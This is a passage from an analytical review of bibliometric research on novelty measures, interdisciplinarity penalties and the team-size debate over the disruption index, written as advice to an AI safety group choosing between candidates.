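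*Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) checked novelty scores against expert opinion. The opinions came from F1000Prime, a service in which biomedical scientists recommended papers and tagged them with labels such as "new finding", "hypothesis" or "confirmation". A valid novelty score should be higher for papers tagged "new finding" or "hypothesis", and no higher for those tagged "confirmation". The study covered papers published from 2013 to 2015. To score atypical pairs, it used the version of the measure that Lee and colleagues had developed for their study of teams.

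The atypicality score mostly behaved as expected. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 7.47% more "new finding" tags. The first-time score matched expectations for only some of the tags, and Bornmann and colleagues questioned its use. Their sample contained only papers that an expert had recommended, so the results show how well the scores distinguish between kinds of good paper but provide little evidence about the rest of the literature.

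| Test | Atypical pairs | First-time pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the citations changes the scores | Passed | Changed only slightly |
| Shuffling changes the relationship with citations received | Passed | Failed |
| Prize-winning and milestone physics papers score higher | Failed | Failed |
| The score is distinct from interdisciplinarity | Failed | Less overlap |
| The score agrees with biomedical experts' tags | Mostly passed | Mostly failed |

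The atypicality measure is better, at least for measuring distance between fields, but the first-time measure gave more consistent results when Wang and colleagues put both into the same analysis. Some effects of atypicality changed direction depending on how they set up the comparison. The late recognition they found is also hard to dismiss as a by-product of the citation network, since it isn't obvious why such a by-product would hold papers back for two years and then help them. Even so, their estimate of 57% higher odds deserves less confidence than its large sample suggests.

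A high novelty score can also come from a reference list that lacks focus. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Novelty Measurement Indicator of Academic Papers*, scored 20,184 papers by how rarely the works in their reference lists cited one another. Papers that nobody had cited scored highest on average, above the top 1% by citations, and papers in *Science* and *Nature* scored lowest. The comparison is rough because social science papers tend to score higher and were over-represented among the uncited papers. Liang and colleagues suggest that very novel work goes unrecognised, but some of the uncited papers may have been ignored because they were poor.

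### New theories, methods and results

References also don't capture ideas that came from outside the literature. Bornmann and colleagues point to interviews in which researchers traced the ideas behind their landmark bibliometrics papers to practical problems and conversations with colleagues. They had cited other work mainly to place the idea in its field. Even when references reflect where an idea came from, they don't show what was new about the paper. Two papers on detecting deceptive AI models could have identical reference lists even if one offers a new theory of deception and the other reports an unexpected experimental result.

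Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*, tried to separate these kinds of novelty. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to find sentences claiming a new theory, method or result in the introductions of 15,322 *Nature Communications* papers. About 61% of the papers claimed only new results, and 37% claimed all three. After controls for factors such as the team's size and reputation, the papers claiming only new results received about 19% more citations over five years and had 43% higher odds of reaching the top 1%.

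If that holds up, adding more kinds of novelty to a paper does not bring it more citations within five years, though a new theory may take longer than that to catch on. The classification is also somewhat unreliable. On 50 papers that the researchers labelled by hand, the model's agreement with their labels scored 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The model found only 41 papers with a new method and a new result but no new theory, which is implausibly few for a journal full of experimental work. It also sorted papers by what their authors claimed, which may differ from what they achieved.

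Other researchers are training tools to predict experts' judgements directly. RAND's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge*, which opened in September 2025, judged entries against experts' novelty ratings of nearly 38,000 papers. Thirty teams took part, according to *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* (Anajama, 2026). *AI identifies scientific novelty* reports that a team from Jülich, a German research centre, won £300,000 with an AI-based method that did best on every criterion. Doing better than the other entries doesn't show that the method can match an expert.

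Agreement with experts may be a misleading target for tools that measure novelty. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) examines reviewers' novelty ratings for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and argues that good papers tend to be both novel and well executed. A tool that recognised only quality would therefore seem to recognise novelty. This problem is particularly relevant to the safety group because many of its candidates will have published at such conferences.

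*Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) scored papers from their text by combining several measures of the distance between the pieces of knowledge in each paper. It found that the scores did not fully match peer judgements, and concluded that such scores could supplement peer review but not replace it. Automated scores are most useful when there are too many papers to read. With two candidates, the group can ask specialists, including at least one from outside machine learning, to read each candidate's best few papers. The value of a novel paper may be easier to see from outside the field.

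## Penalties for interdisciplinary papers, careers and grant proposals

Funders and universities praise interdisciplinary research, which draws on two or more fields, but many researchers believe that doing it puts them at a disadvantage. The evidence suggests that the penalties are mainly slower work and a lower chance of winning grants. Journals seem to treat interdisciplinary manuscripts much like any others. The effect on citations depends on how researchers measure interdisciplinarity and how many years of citations they count.

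A penalty can be fair. If a journal rejects Ana's paper on AI models that hide their abilities, the reviewers may be prejudiced against psychiatry, or Ana may have misunderstood the field. To separate bias from quality, researchers need to compare judgements of equally good work, which is hard because nobody can measure quality directly.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Interdisciplinarity has three components, which researchers usually calculate from the fields that a paper cites. Variety is the number of fields, balance is how evenly the references divide among them, and disparity is how far apart the fields are. Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, used these formulas:

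variety = *n*

balance = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* / ln *n*

disparity = Σ *dᵢⱼ* / *n*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of fields, *pᵢ* is the share of references to field *i*, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between fields *i* and *j*. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two fields' citation patterns, so it is near 0 for similar fields and near 1 for unrelated ones. Rao-Stirling diversity, Σ *pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ*, combines all three components. The sums for disparity and Rao-Stirling diversity count each pair of different fields in both orders.

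The choice of measure can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose three papers have 20 references each, machine learning and psychiatry are 0.9 apart, and every other pair of fields is 0.3 apart.

| Fields cited | Variety | Balance | Disparity | Combined index | Citations received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 machine learning, 2 psychiatry | 2 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 30 |
| 10 machine learning, 10 statistics | 2 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 10 |
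| 14 machine learning, 2 statistics, 2 linguistics, 2 engineering | 4 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 20 |

A researcher who measures disparity will conclude that interdisciplinary work does well, because the psychiatry paper has 30 citations and the others average 15, but one who measures balance will conclude the opposite, because citations fall as balance rises. Variety makes no difference, since the four-field paper has 20 citations and the two-field papers also average 20. The combined index is almost the same for all three papers, so it cannot explain why one has three times as many citations as another.

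The same components can describe a person. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* (2022) calculated them from the journals in which young American physicists and psychologists published. Ben, with his papers on insect behaviour, tax law and neural networks, would score high on disparity. Someone who has worked in six neighbouring branches of computer science would score higher on variety and much lower on disparity, although an employer might call both generalists.

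### Citations after three, five and thirteen years

Yegros-Yegros and colleagues applied the formulas to 62,408 articles from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science and one branch of physics. The combined index had no detectable relationship with citations over five years, but its components did. Papers that cited more fields received more citations, while papers that cited distant fields or divided their references evenly among fields received fewer.

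*Interdisciplinarity and Impact* (Wang, Thijs and Glänzel, 2015) studied 646,669 articles from 2001 and counted their citations over three years and over thirteen. It compared papers within the same journal, controlling for length, number of authors, international collaboration and number of references. It extracted the three components statistically from seven common indicators, so its measures differ a little from the formulas above.

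The table shows how citations changed when each component rose by one standard deviation. The five-year column is a rough conversion of the estimates by Yegros-Yegros and colleagues, for a paper with an average number of citations.

| Component | 3 years | 5 years | 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 1.3% fewer | About 17% more | 1.5% more |
| Balance | No clear difference | About 9% fewer | 2.4% fewer |
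| Disparity | 2.3% fewer | About 5% fewer | 6% more |

Longer reference lists probably explain part of the large five-year figure for variety, because papers with more references tend to cite more fields and be cited more often. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel controlled for the exact number of references. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues left it out of their main analysis, but the direction of their results stayed largely the same when they added a rough control as a check.

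Papers that combined distant fields were at a disadvantage at first but eventually had a small advantage of 6% more citations, or one extra citation for a paper that would otherwise have had 17.

Yegros-Yegros and colleagues offered two explanations for the early penalty. Distant combinations may fail more often because collaborators struggle to understand each other and coordinate, or readers may be slow to appreciate them. As with first-time combinations, the later reversal suggests the papers were not simply worse, which favours the second explanation.

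That argument doesn't work for balance. Evenly balanced papers collected their citations early and were then cited less, so their disadvantage grew with time. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel could not tell whether work that follows the logic of two fields equally is harder to turn into something useful, or whether neither field treats such a paper as its own. In the second case, even thirteen years of citations would understate the paper's value.

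Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 9.2 million papers published between 2000 and 2012. They took pairs of subdisciplines and compared how often papers citing both were cited with the average for papers citing each one. Papers citing both beat both averages for 69.9% of pairs and beat neither for only 3.3%. Mean citations rose with the distance between the subdisciplines, from 1.26 times the expected number for the closest tenth of pairs to 1.72 times for the most distant tenth.

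This method ignores balance. A paper with 18 machine learning references and two from psychiatry counts toward the same pair of fields as a paper with ten of each. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues pointed out that a pair can therefore count as distant interdisciplinarity even if the paper takes very little from one of the fields. Such papers are unbalanced, and both other studies found that unbalanced papers do better.

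The method also gives more weight to papers that cite many subdisciplines. A paper citing two subdisciplines contributes one pair, while a paper citing ten contributes 45. If the first paper has 5 citations and the second has 15, the average per paper is 10, but the average per pair is 14.8. Larivière and colleagues found that papers citing many subdisciplines were cited more, but they did not control for the number of authors or references. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues also found a slightly positive correlation between disparity and citations, which turned negative once they added their controls.

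Finally, Larivière and colleagues kept only pairs that at least 30 papers had cited, which removed nearly half of the possible pairs. This left out combinations that very few people tried, some of which may have failed.

Overall, papers with a clear home field that borrow a little from elsewhere, like Ana's, tended to do better in these studies. This fits Uzzi and colleagues' finding that hit papers tend to mix mostly familiar journal pairs with a few unusual ones. *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* (2025) found something similar for teams. Impact tended to fall as a team's past work was spread more evenly across subjects or covered more disparate ones, and teams with a shared focus had more success. This is a reason to be cautious about assembling a team from unrelated fields, though such teams may have taken on harder problems.

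### Fewer papers, with more citations each

Citation studies start with published papers, so they miss any difficulty in producing them. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, looked for that difficulty by studying almost 900 scientists at American research centres and their 32,000 articles. Scientists who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers, but their papers received more citations. Leahey and colleagues call such work high-risk and high-reward, and found that the outcome depends partly on how interdisciplinary the scientist's field already is.

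The lower output could come from the work itself or from trouble with reviewers. In *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, Leahey (2017) writes that the largest hurdle comes early, when scientists plan, coordinate and carry out the research. They have to learn new concepts, literatures and techniques, and members of interdisciplinary teams struggle to communicate. Peer review caused less trouble than Leahey had expected.

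Leahey's slides, *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research*, describe interviews with 18 scholars who held Mellon Foundation fellowships. They said that interdisciplinary work takes extra time and commitment, and described hurdles in having it evaluated. The interviews illustrate these difficulties but can't show how common they are, because the sample is small and everyone in it chose to cross fields.

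If Leahey's explanation is right, most of the productivity penalty comes from the extra work that interdisciplinary research takes, rather than from bias. The AI safety group can avoid biased journals by putting its work online, but Ana will still have to spend months learning psychiatry. Ben may already have done some of that learning, at least in the fields he knows.

The higher citations per paper are harder to interpret, because breadth may have made the papers more useful, or scientists may have finished only their most promising interdisciplinary projects. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues note that the successes of interdisciplinary research are better known than its failures, which include the Rockefeller Foundation's programmes on human biology in the 1920s and human ecology in the 1940s.

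### Grant proposals

The clearest sign of a penalty in evaluation comes from grants. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) found that interdisciplinary proposals in Australia were less likely to win funding. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, note that this result relies on the fields applicants declared themselves. Declaring several fields also signals which kinds of work a proposal should be judged against, so the penalty may partly reflect how funders organise their panels. Xiang and colleagues also cite a study by Seeber and colleagues that found a weaker penalty where review panels did not belong to particular disciplines. If interdisciplinary proposals were simply worse, the type of panel should not matter much.

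*Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) is more encouraging. It followed researchers in the UK and found that those whose grants spanned disciplines eventually did better at winning funding than comparable specialists. This is compatible with the Australian finding about proposals, because a researcher whose proposals fail more often can still do well over a career, for example by having more funders to apply to. But the UK data covered only successful grants, so they leave out anyone who tried interdisciplinary work and never won a grant.

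Neither study can show whether reviewers treated equally good proposals differently. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) came closer with an experiment at an American medical school. The school held a competition for research ideas about endocrine-related disease and received 150 proposals. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some from outside the subject, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to evaluate. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities.

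Randomly assigning evaluators largely prevents differences in proposal quality from distorting the comparison. Each proposal was assigned at random to some evaluators who worked close to its subject and others who worked far from it, so its merits could not explain a difference between the two groups' scores.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, a difference of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale across the range of distances in the experiment. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws, while people from further away see an idea's promise more easily than the problems with carrying it out. The pattern did not fit the theory that evaluators favour or attack nearby work out of self-interest. In a simulation that used only the closest experts, proposals moved by an average of more than 30 places in the ranking.

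This evidence counts against the view that reviewers mark down whatever they don't understand. An interdisciplinary proposal lies partly outside each reviewer's expertise, so it might receive gentler scores. The same effect could mislead the safety group. If machine learning researchers review a research plan from each candidate, they may find more faults in the specialist's plan only because they know where to look.

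The experiment also provides some evidence of a penalty for novelty. Scores rose with small amounts of novelty, but highly novel proposals scored lower. This penalty was about as large as the one for proposals close to an evaluator's expertise. Boudreau and colleagues suspect that evaluators misjudge ideas outside the established way of thinking. But the researchers could not assign novelty at random, and they accept that highly novel proposals may be worse on average.

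### Manuscripts at journals

Evaluators seem more welcoming of novelty in finished work. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, two in the life sciences and 47 in the physical sciences. They measured novelty and conventionality with the journal-pair method of Uzzi and colleagues. The journals accepted about 32% of the manuscripts. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, after controls. The gap between the most and least conventional fifths was larger, at 19.9 points in favor of the most conventional.

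Editors were responsible for most of the preference for novelty. They were more likely to send novel manuscripts out for review, whereas reviewers' recommendations had little to do with novelty. In their final decisions, editors accepted the most novel manuscripts 7 percentage points more often than the least novel, even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, the gap was 18 points. Reviewers also did not disagree more about novel manuscripts, although such disagreement is often given as a reason journals might reject them.

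Manuscripts that cited a wider range of journals, relative to the length of their reference lists, were accepted less often. Each standard deviation increase in this range went with an acceptance rate 4.6 percentage points lower. Nearly all of this difference came from the biology journal *Cell Reports*, and neither *Cell* nor the physical science journals showed a clear effect.

These results could miss some bias against novelty because Teplitskiy and colleagues took most reference lists from published versions. A rejected manuscript therefore entered the data only if they could trace it to a later publication, and they could not trace 46% of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected. If novel manuscripts are less likely to be published elsewhere after rejection, journals will look more favourable to novelty than they are. In a smaller set of manuscripts for which they had the original submissions,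 more novel manuscripts were still more likely to be accepted.

Teplitskiy and colleagues use a model by Gross and Bergstrom to explain why funders and journals might differ without either being biased. A surprising idea is by definition one that most experts think is probably wrong. A reviewer who gives it a one-in-ten chance of being right can reasonably fund something else. If the researchers do the work anyway and it succeeds, the same reviewer can reasonably recommend the paper, because the results have changed her mind. If this explanation is right, the group should expect unusual research plans to sound unconvincing, and should give weight to any early results a candidate can show.

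Xiang and colleagues studied interdisciplinarity more directly in 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals of one physics publisher between 2018 and 2022. They judged each manuscript's topic from its title and abstract, and its knowledge base separately from its references. For example, a manuscript about neural networks that cites psychiatry has a broad knowledge base but a fairly narrow topic. A manuscript about whether psychiatric interviews would work on AI models has a broad topic, whatever it cites.

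A one-standard-deviation increase in the breadth of the topic was associated with an acceptance rate 1.2 percentage points lower, while the same increase in the breadth of the references was associated with a rate 0.9 points higher. The penalty for a broad topic disappeared when the references were also broad. This may be because reviewers want to see their own field represented, or because a broad question needs broad evidence to answer it well.

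Journals that the publisher listed as interdisciplinary, or under several subjects, were more likely than single-subject journals to accept manuscripts that were broad in either way. This suggests that acceptance depends partly on the match between a manuscript and its judges, although authors may also send their better interdisciplinary work to interdisciplinary journals.

Xiang and colleagues controlled for the authors' publication records but could not measure the quality of the manuscripts. They also lost about 43% of submissions, mostly because they could not match them to a public database. Poorly received manuscripts may be over-represented among the missing submissions, so the penalty could be larger than it looks. Still, a difference of about one percentage point is far smaller than researchers' complaints suggest. *Seven recommendations for scientists, universities, and funders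 to embrace interdisciplinarity* (2024) argues that a shortage of suitable reviewers leads to unfair rejections and long delays. That may well happen to particular papers, but interdisciplinary papers were not at a large disadvantage on average in these journals, though acceptance rates would not show delays.

### References to fields that a paper barely uses

If a broad reference list helps a manuscript, authors have a reason to add references they hardly use, and bibliometric studies would count these as evidence of breadth.

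*How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco, 2026) examined how 2,031 papers use the works they cite. The papers apply language-processing methods to social questions, a subject close to machine learning. The researchers labelled a sample of citations by purpose, trained a model to recognise those purposes, and rated engagement from 1 to 5 based on each citation's purpose and position in the paper. In one example of deep engagement, a paper cites evidence that people with depression use pronouns differently, and therefore keeps pronouns in its analysis, although language researchers often discard such common words.

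Engagement like this was rare. About 64% of all cited works received the lowest rating, and only 2.4% received one of the top two. These figures include works from the papers' own field, and authors engaged less deeply with other fields in every year but one. So well over half of the works cited from other fields probably had little influence on the papers citing them.

In the labelled sample, 39% of the 413 citations to other fields only mentioned related work, about the same share as for citations within the field. The main difference was that authors directly used a method or tool in 13% of citations to other fields, compared with 21% of citations within their own. Citations to other fields were more likely to support a claim or define a term.

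The ratings are approximate. Sudharsan and colleagues built the rating model from 100 examples scored by experts, and it matched the experts' exact score only 56% of the time, though it was usually close. The result also comes from one area of research. But it shows a weakness in every study that infers breadth from references, including those on atypical and first-time combinations. If many references to distant fields are superficial, those studies may underestimate the effect of seriously using another field's knowledge, or they may be measuring something else, such as how widely an author reads. A candidate's reference lists are equally weak evidence of breadth, so the group would learn more by asking which decisions in a paper would have been different without the other field.

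## Team size and disruption, from the 2019 finding to its re-analyses

Most of the studies so far looked at what a paper cites and how many later papers cite it. The disruption index also uses what those later papers cite. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) used the index to compare teams of different sizes, and found that small teams tended to start new directions while large teams tended to develop existing ones. Other researchers have since disagreed about whether this difference is real or produced by the index. In the most thorough estimates, the effect of team size is very small, and its direction depends on the method.

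### The disruption index

Funk and Owen-Smith designed the index in 2017 to study patents. If later authors cite a paper without citing the works it built on, the paper has probably replaced those works. If they cite the paper together with its sources, it has probably added to them. The score is

*D* = (*nᵢ* − *nⱼ*) / (*nᵢ* + *nⱼ* + *nₖ*)

where *nᵢ* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *nⱼ* is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and *nₖ* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. Scores near 1 mean disruption, and scores near −1 mean development.

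Suppose Ana's paper on AI models that hide their abilities has only two references, a psychiatry article and a machine learning article. Eight later papers cite Ana's paper. Six of them cite neither reference, one also cites the psychiatry article, and one also cites the machine learning article. Another 12 papers don't cite Ana's paper, but four of them cite the psychiatry article and eight cite the machine learning article. The paper's disruption score is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12) = 0.2.

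That would be an exceptional score for a real paper. Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars to name disruptive papers, and their choices averaged 0.21, which is in the top 2%. Most papers score close to zero because *nₖ* is usually huge, as *A proposal to improve the calculation of the disruption index* (2024) points out. Scientists often build on famous work, and far more papers cite that work than cite the paper that builds on it.

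Lin, Li and Wu (2025) measure this imbalance in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*. For the median paper, the most-cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. That reference typically received about 40% of all citations to the paper's references. They conclude that a high disruption score mainly shows that a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as Watson and Crick's double helix displaced Pauling and Corey's triple-helix model of DNA.

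An important paper can have a negative score. Wu and colleagues compare two famous physics papers with similar numbers of citations. A 1987 paper by Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced self-organised criticality, the idea that some systems drift by themselves towards a state in which a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of any size. Most later papers cite it without its sources, so it scores 0.86, in the top 1%. A 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues, which helped win Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize, reported a Bose-Einstein condensate in a gas of sodium atoms. Bose and Einstein's work had predicted this state of matter in the 1920s. Later papers nearly always cite the 1995 paper alongside Bose, Einstein and other forerunners, so it scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%.

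### Small and large teams in the 2019 study

Wu and colleagues collected 42 million journal articles published between 1954 and 2014, 5 million US patents, and 16 million software projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For software, they treated copying another project's code as a citation. They could score only 24 million of the articles, 2.5 million of the patents and 26,900 of the software projects.

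As teams grew from one person to 50, average disruption scores fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Among solo papers, 8.6% reached the top 5% for disruption, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. However, papers with ten authors were 50% more likely than average to reach the top 5% by citations.

Small teams also cited older and less popular work, and their own papers took longer to attract attention. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams need steady funding and therefore prefer problems that others already consider important.

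Wu and colleagues tested whether small teams score higher on disruption simply because original people prefer them. They compared papers by the same person, using 96 million author-paper pairings, and found that a person's papers still scored lower when the team was larger. They concluded that most of the effect comes from people moving between smaller and larger teams. The comparison relied on software that assigned papers to people, and in one check more than a fifth of its matches were wrong.

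Comparing papers by the same person also doesn't account for differences between projects. A physicist might develop a speculative theory alone and later join 30 colleagues to run an experiment that the field is waiting for. The experimental paper would have a lower disruption score because of the question it answers, whatever the team's size. Wu and colleagues addressed part of this problem by separating papers with and without figures, as a rough way to tell experiments from theory. Larger teams had lower scores in both groups.

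Their results on funding suggest that small size alone does not make a team disruptive. Among 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Funders may choose cautious projects, or a small team may lose its freedom to change direction once it has promised to carry out a plan. Either could also happen inside an AI safety organisation.

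The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, but computer science and engineering were consistent exceptions. The study's database indexed only journal articles, whereas researchers in those fields publish much of their best work at conferences. Wu and colleagues therefore had an unrepresentative set of computer science papers, and they could not see citations from conference papers to the articles they scored. Their study is poor evidence on whether the pattern holds in machine learning.

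### Citation inflation and citation windows

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argued that the index mixes up disruption with changes in how much scientists cite. They rewrote the formula as

*D* = *d* / (1 + *R*)

where *d* = (*nᵢ* − *nⱼ*) / (*nᵢ* + *nⱼ*) and *R* = *nₖ* / (*nᵢ* + *nⱼ*). For Ana's paper, *d* is 0.5 and *R* is 1.5, which again gives 0.2. The value of *d* must lie between −1 and 1, but *R* has no upper limit. If scientists publish more papers and cite more works in each, *R* grows and scores shrink towards zero.

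The total number of citations grows by about 5% a year and doubles roughly every 14 years, a trend that Petersen and colleagues call citation inflation. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same decades, so a study that pools papers from different years could find lower disruption scores for large teams even if team size made no difference.

Petersen and colleagues tested the argument on articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. From 2011 to 2015 the journal offered authors a longer, online-only format. Articles in this format averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others, but had similar team sizes and numbers of citations. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for the whole gap. This is good evidence that longer reference lists move both positive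 and negative scores closer to zero, not that they make papers look less disruptive.

Petersen and colleagues then examined 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. They compared each article with others from the same journal and year, and controlled for its numbers of references and citations. With these controls, larger teams had slightly higher disruption scores, but the difference between teams of two and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations. They also objected to the 2019 study's use of percentiles, because most scores lie so close together that a tiny change can move a paper past millions of others.

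The original group's reply, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), argued that the five-year citation window used by Petersen and colleagues is too short for small teams, whose papers gain recognition late. Lin and colleagues reproduced the positive effect with a five-year window, but the effect turned negative with windows of ten years or more. Papers with longer windows were also older, which could have explained the change, so the researchers scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over both five and twenty years. They found the same reversal.

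The length of the window cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2019 study found lower scores for large teams even over five years. The positive effect appeared only with both a short window and controls for references and citations. Lin and colleagues' reply also did not compare the same person's work in small and large teams, so differences between the people in those teams could have affected the result.

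Researchers also dispute whether science as a whole has become less disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023 that average disruption scores had fallen by around 90% since 1945. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) describe a critique by Holst and colleagues that *Nature* took three years to publish. Holst and colleagues attribute most of the decline to faulty data, including records with no references. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, it can't show that later papers cite both the paper and its references, so the paper receives the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it.

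Park and colleagues reject the critique. Curry and Waltman do not take a side, but they blame part of the confusion on closed data, because Park and colleagues could not share their records, so the critics had to use another database. Missing references can also distort comparisons between teams if the records are less complete for one kind of team.

### Results from 320 models

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to find out which choices caused the disagreement. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices to show whether a result depends on one of them. To avoid errors from missing references, they kept only papers whose entire reference lists were in their database. This reduced the 8.6 million publications from 2000–2005 to 187,103, and further requirements left 108,322.

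They varied six choices:

- The number of a paper's references that a later paper must cite to count in *nⱼ*, from one to five
- The citation window, which was 5, 10 or 15 years, or ran to 2023
- Whether to control for citations
- Whether to control for references
- Whether to include papers with extremely high numbers of either
- Whether to use a within-person comparison

Leibel and Bornmann included the first choice because some citations are little more than habit. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023), a literature review, explains that if a disruptive paper cites a famous work, later authors may cite it too, even if the new paper has made it unnecessary. Requiring several shared references makes it less likely that one habitual citation will change a paper's score.

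Of the 320 models these combinations gave, larger teams had significantly lower scores in 222 and significantly higher scores in 38, with no significant difference in the other 60. Leibel and Bornmann reproduced both earlier results from the same papers. Scores fell by 0.024 standard deviations for each additional author under Wu and colleagues' approach, and rose by 0.006 under Petersen and colleagues' approach.

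The estimate depended most on how the index was defined, whether people were compared with themselves, and whether citations were controlled for. Comparing people with themselves lowered the estimate, while controlling for citations raised it. Longer citation windows raised it slightly on average, which does not fit Lin and colleagues' explanation of the reversal.

Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 models they considered most defensible. All 60 compared people with themselves, controlled for citations and used a window of at least ten years. Larger teams had significantly lower scores in 58 of them, but the average fall was only 0.009 standard deviations per additional author, and the largest was 0.015.

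The average estimate puts a team of seven about 0.05 standard deviations below a team of two on disruption. The gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile was 0.30 standard deviations, six times as large. That comparison probably exaggerates the differences between authors, because the sample contained only about three papers per author and one unusual paper could change an author's ranking a lot. Still, it gives the AI safety group little reason to worry that adding a member would make the team too big to be original.

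The agreement among the 60 models is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because they all use the same papers. The method also understates the uncertainty, because a paper with several authors enters the data several times. About half the papers came from biology and a third from medicine, but only 1% came from engineering.

Controlling for citations is debatable too. Leibel and Bornmann treat citation counts as a confounder that researchers should control for. But papers collect citations after the team has done its work, so the counts may partly result from team size. Controlling for them could then hide some of team size's effect on disruption.

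### Equalising reference lists

Huang and Xie reopened the dispute in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, an analysis of 47 million publications from OpenAlex. They reproduced the original finding that disruption declines with team size, but attributed the decline largely to larger teams' longer reference lists.

A longer reference list lowers the score in two ways. Suppose Ana adds a third reference. One of the six papers that had cited her paper but neither of its references also cites the new one, so it moves from *nᵢ* to *nⱼ*. Six more papers cite the new reference but not her paper, which adds six to *nₖ*. Her score falls to (5 − 3) / (5 + 3 + 18), or 0.08, less than half of what it was, although nobody's use of her paper has changed.

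Huang and Xie tested how much of this is arithmetic by shuffling citations between papers, which removes any real pattern of disruption. Scores still fell as reference lists grew longer, by about 85% as much as in the real data, but they approached zero without becoming negative. Arithmetic therefore explains why papers with long reference lists have weak scores, but not why so many real papers have negative ones.

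Next, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers with two or more authors until their lists were as short as those of solo papers. When they recalculated the scores, larger teams scored as more disruptive with every citation window from two years to thirty, and with no limit on the window. If the window had caused the earlier disagreement, at least some of these results should still have shown larger teams as less disruptive.

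The deletion may correct too much, because it hides some of the earlier work that a paper did build on. If Huang and Xie deleted Ana's third reference, her score would return to 0.2, even though later authors still cite that work alongside hers. The procedure also removes references only from teams' papers, which raises their scores relative to those of solo authors. Huang and Xie accept that deletion changes more than the length of the reference list, and they present the reversal as a check on the index, not as an estimate of the effect of team size.

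Their supplement also complicates the claim that larger teams cite more. From the 1970s through the 1990s, solo papers had longer reference lists on average than papers by teams of any size. In the 1980s, solo papers averaged 24.7 references and papers with ten or more authors averaged 22.3. The largest teams had longer lists than solo authors before 1970, when such teams were rare, and again from the 2000s. In the 2010s, solo papers averaged 35.8 references and the largest teams' papers averaged 43.1. The explanation could still be right, because averages don't show the many solo papers with very short lists, where scores are highest. But the main test of deletion used papers from before 1990, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, when solo papers averaged more references than team papers.

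Comparing only papers with the same number of references would be cleaner. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), another reply from the original group, does this with 9.4 million journal articles. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, teams were more likely than solo authors to be in the bottom 5% for disruption, especially teams of ten or more. This supports half of the 2019 finding, that large teams develop existing work. The reply gives no matching result for the top 5%, so it does not show that small teams disrupt more when the number of references is the same.

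The two groups also disagree about how scores change with the number of references. Huang and Xie found that scores fall steeply up to about 30 references and then level off near zero. Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend among papers with the same team size. Both groups used OpenAlex but selected papers differently. The shuffled networks and the test on long-format articles both support the view that reference lists affect the size of the score.

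### Confounder or part of teamwork

Whether researchers should hold the number of references constant depends on why larger teams cite more. If scientists in all fields now cite more for reasons unrelated to teamwork, researchers should hold it constant, because it is then a confounder, an outside factor that makes two unrelated things look connected.

But if Ana invites a psychiatrist to join her project, the paper may cite more psychiatry because it uses more psychiatry. The longer reference list is then a result of adding to the team. A researcher who compares the paper only with others that have equally long lists will miss any effect of the extra knowledge.

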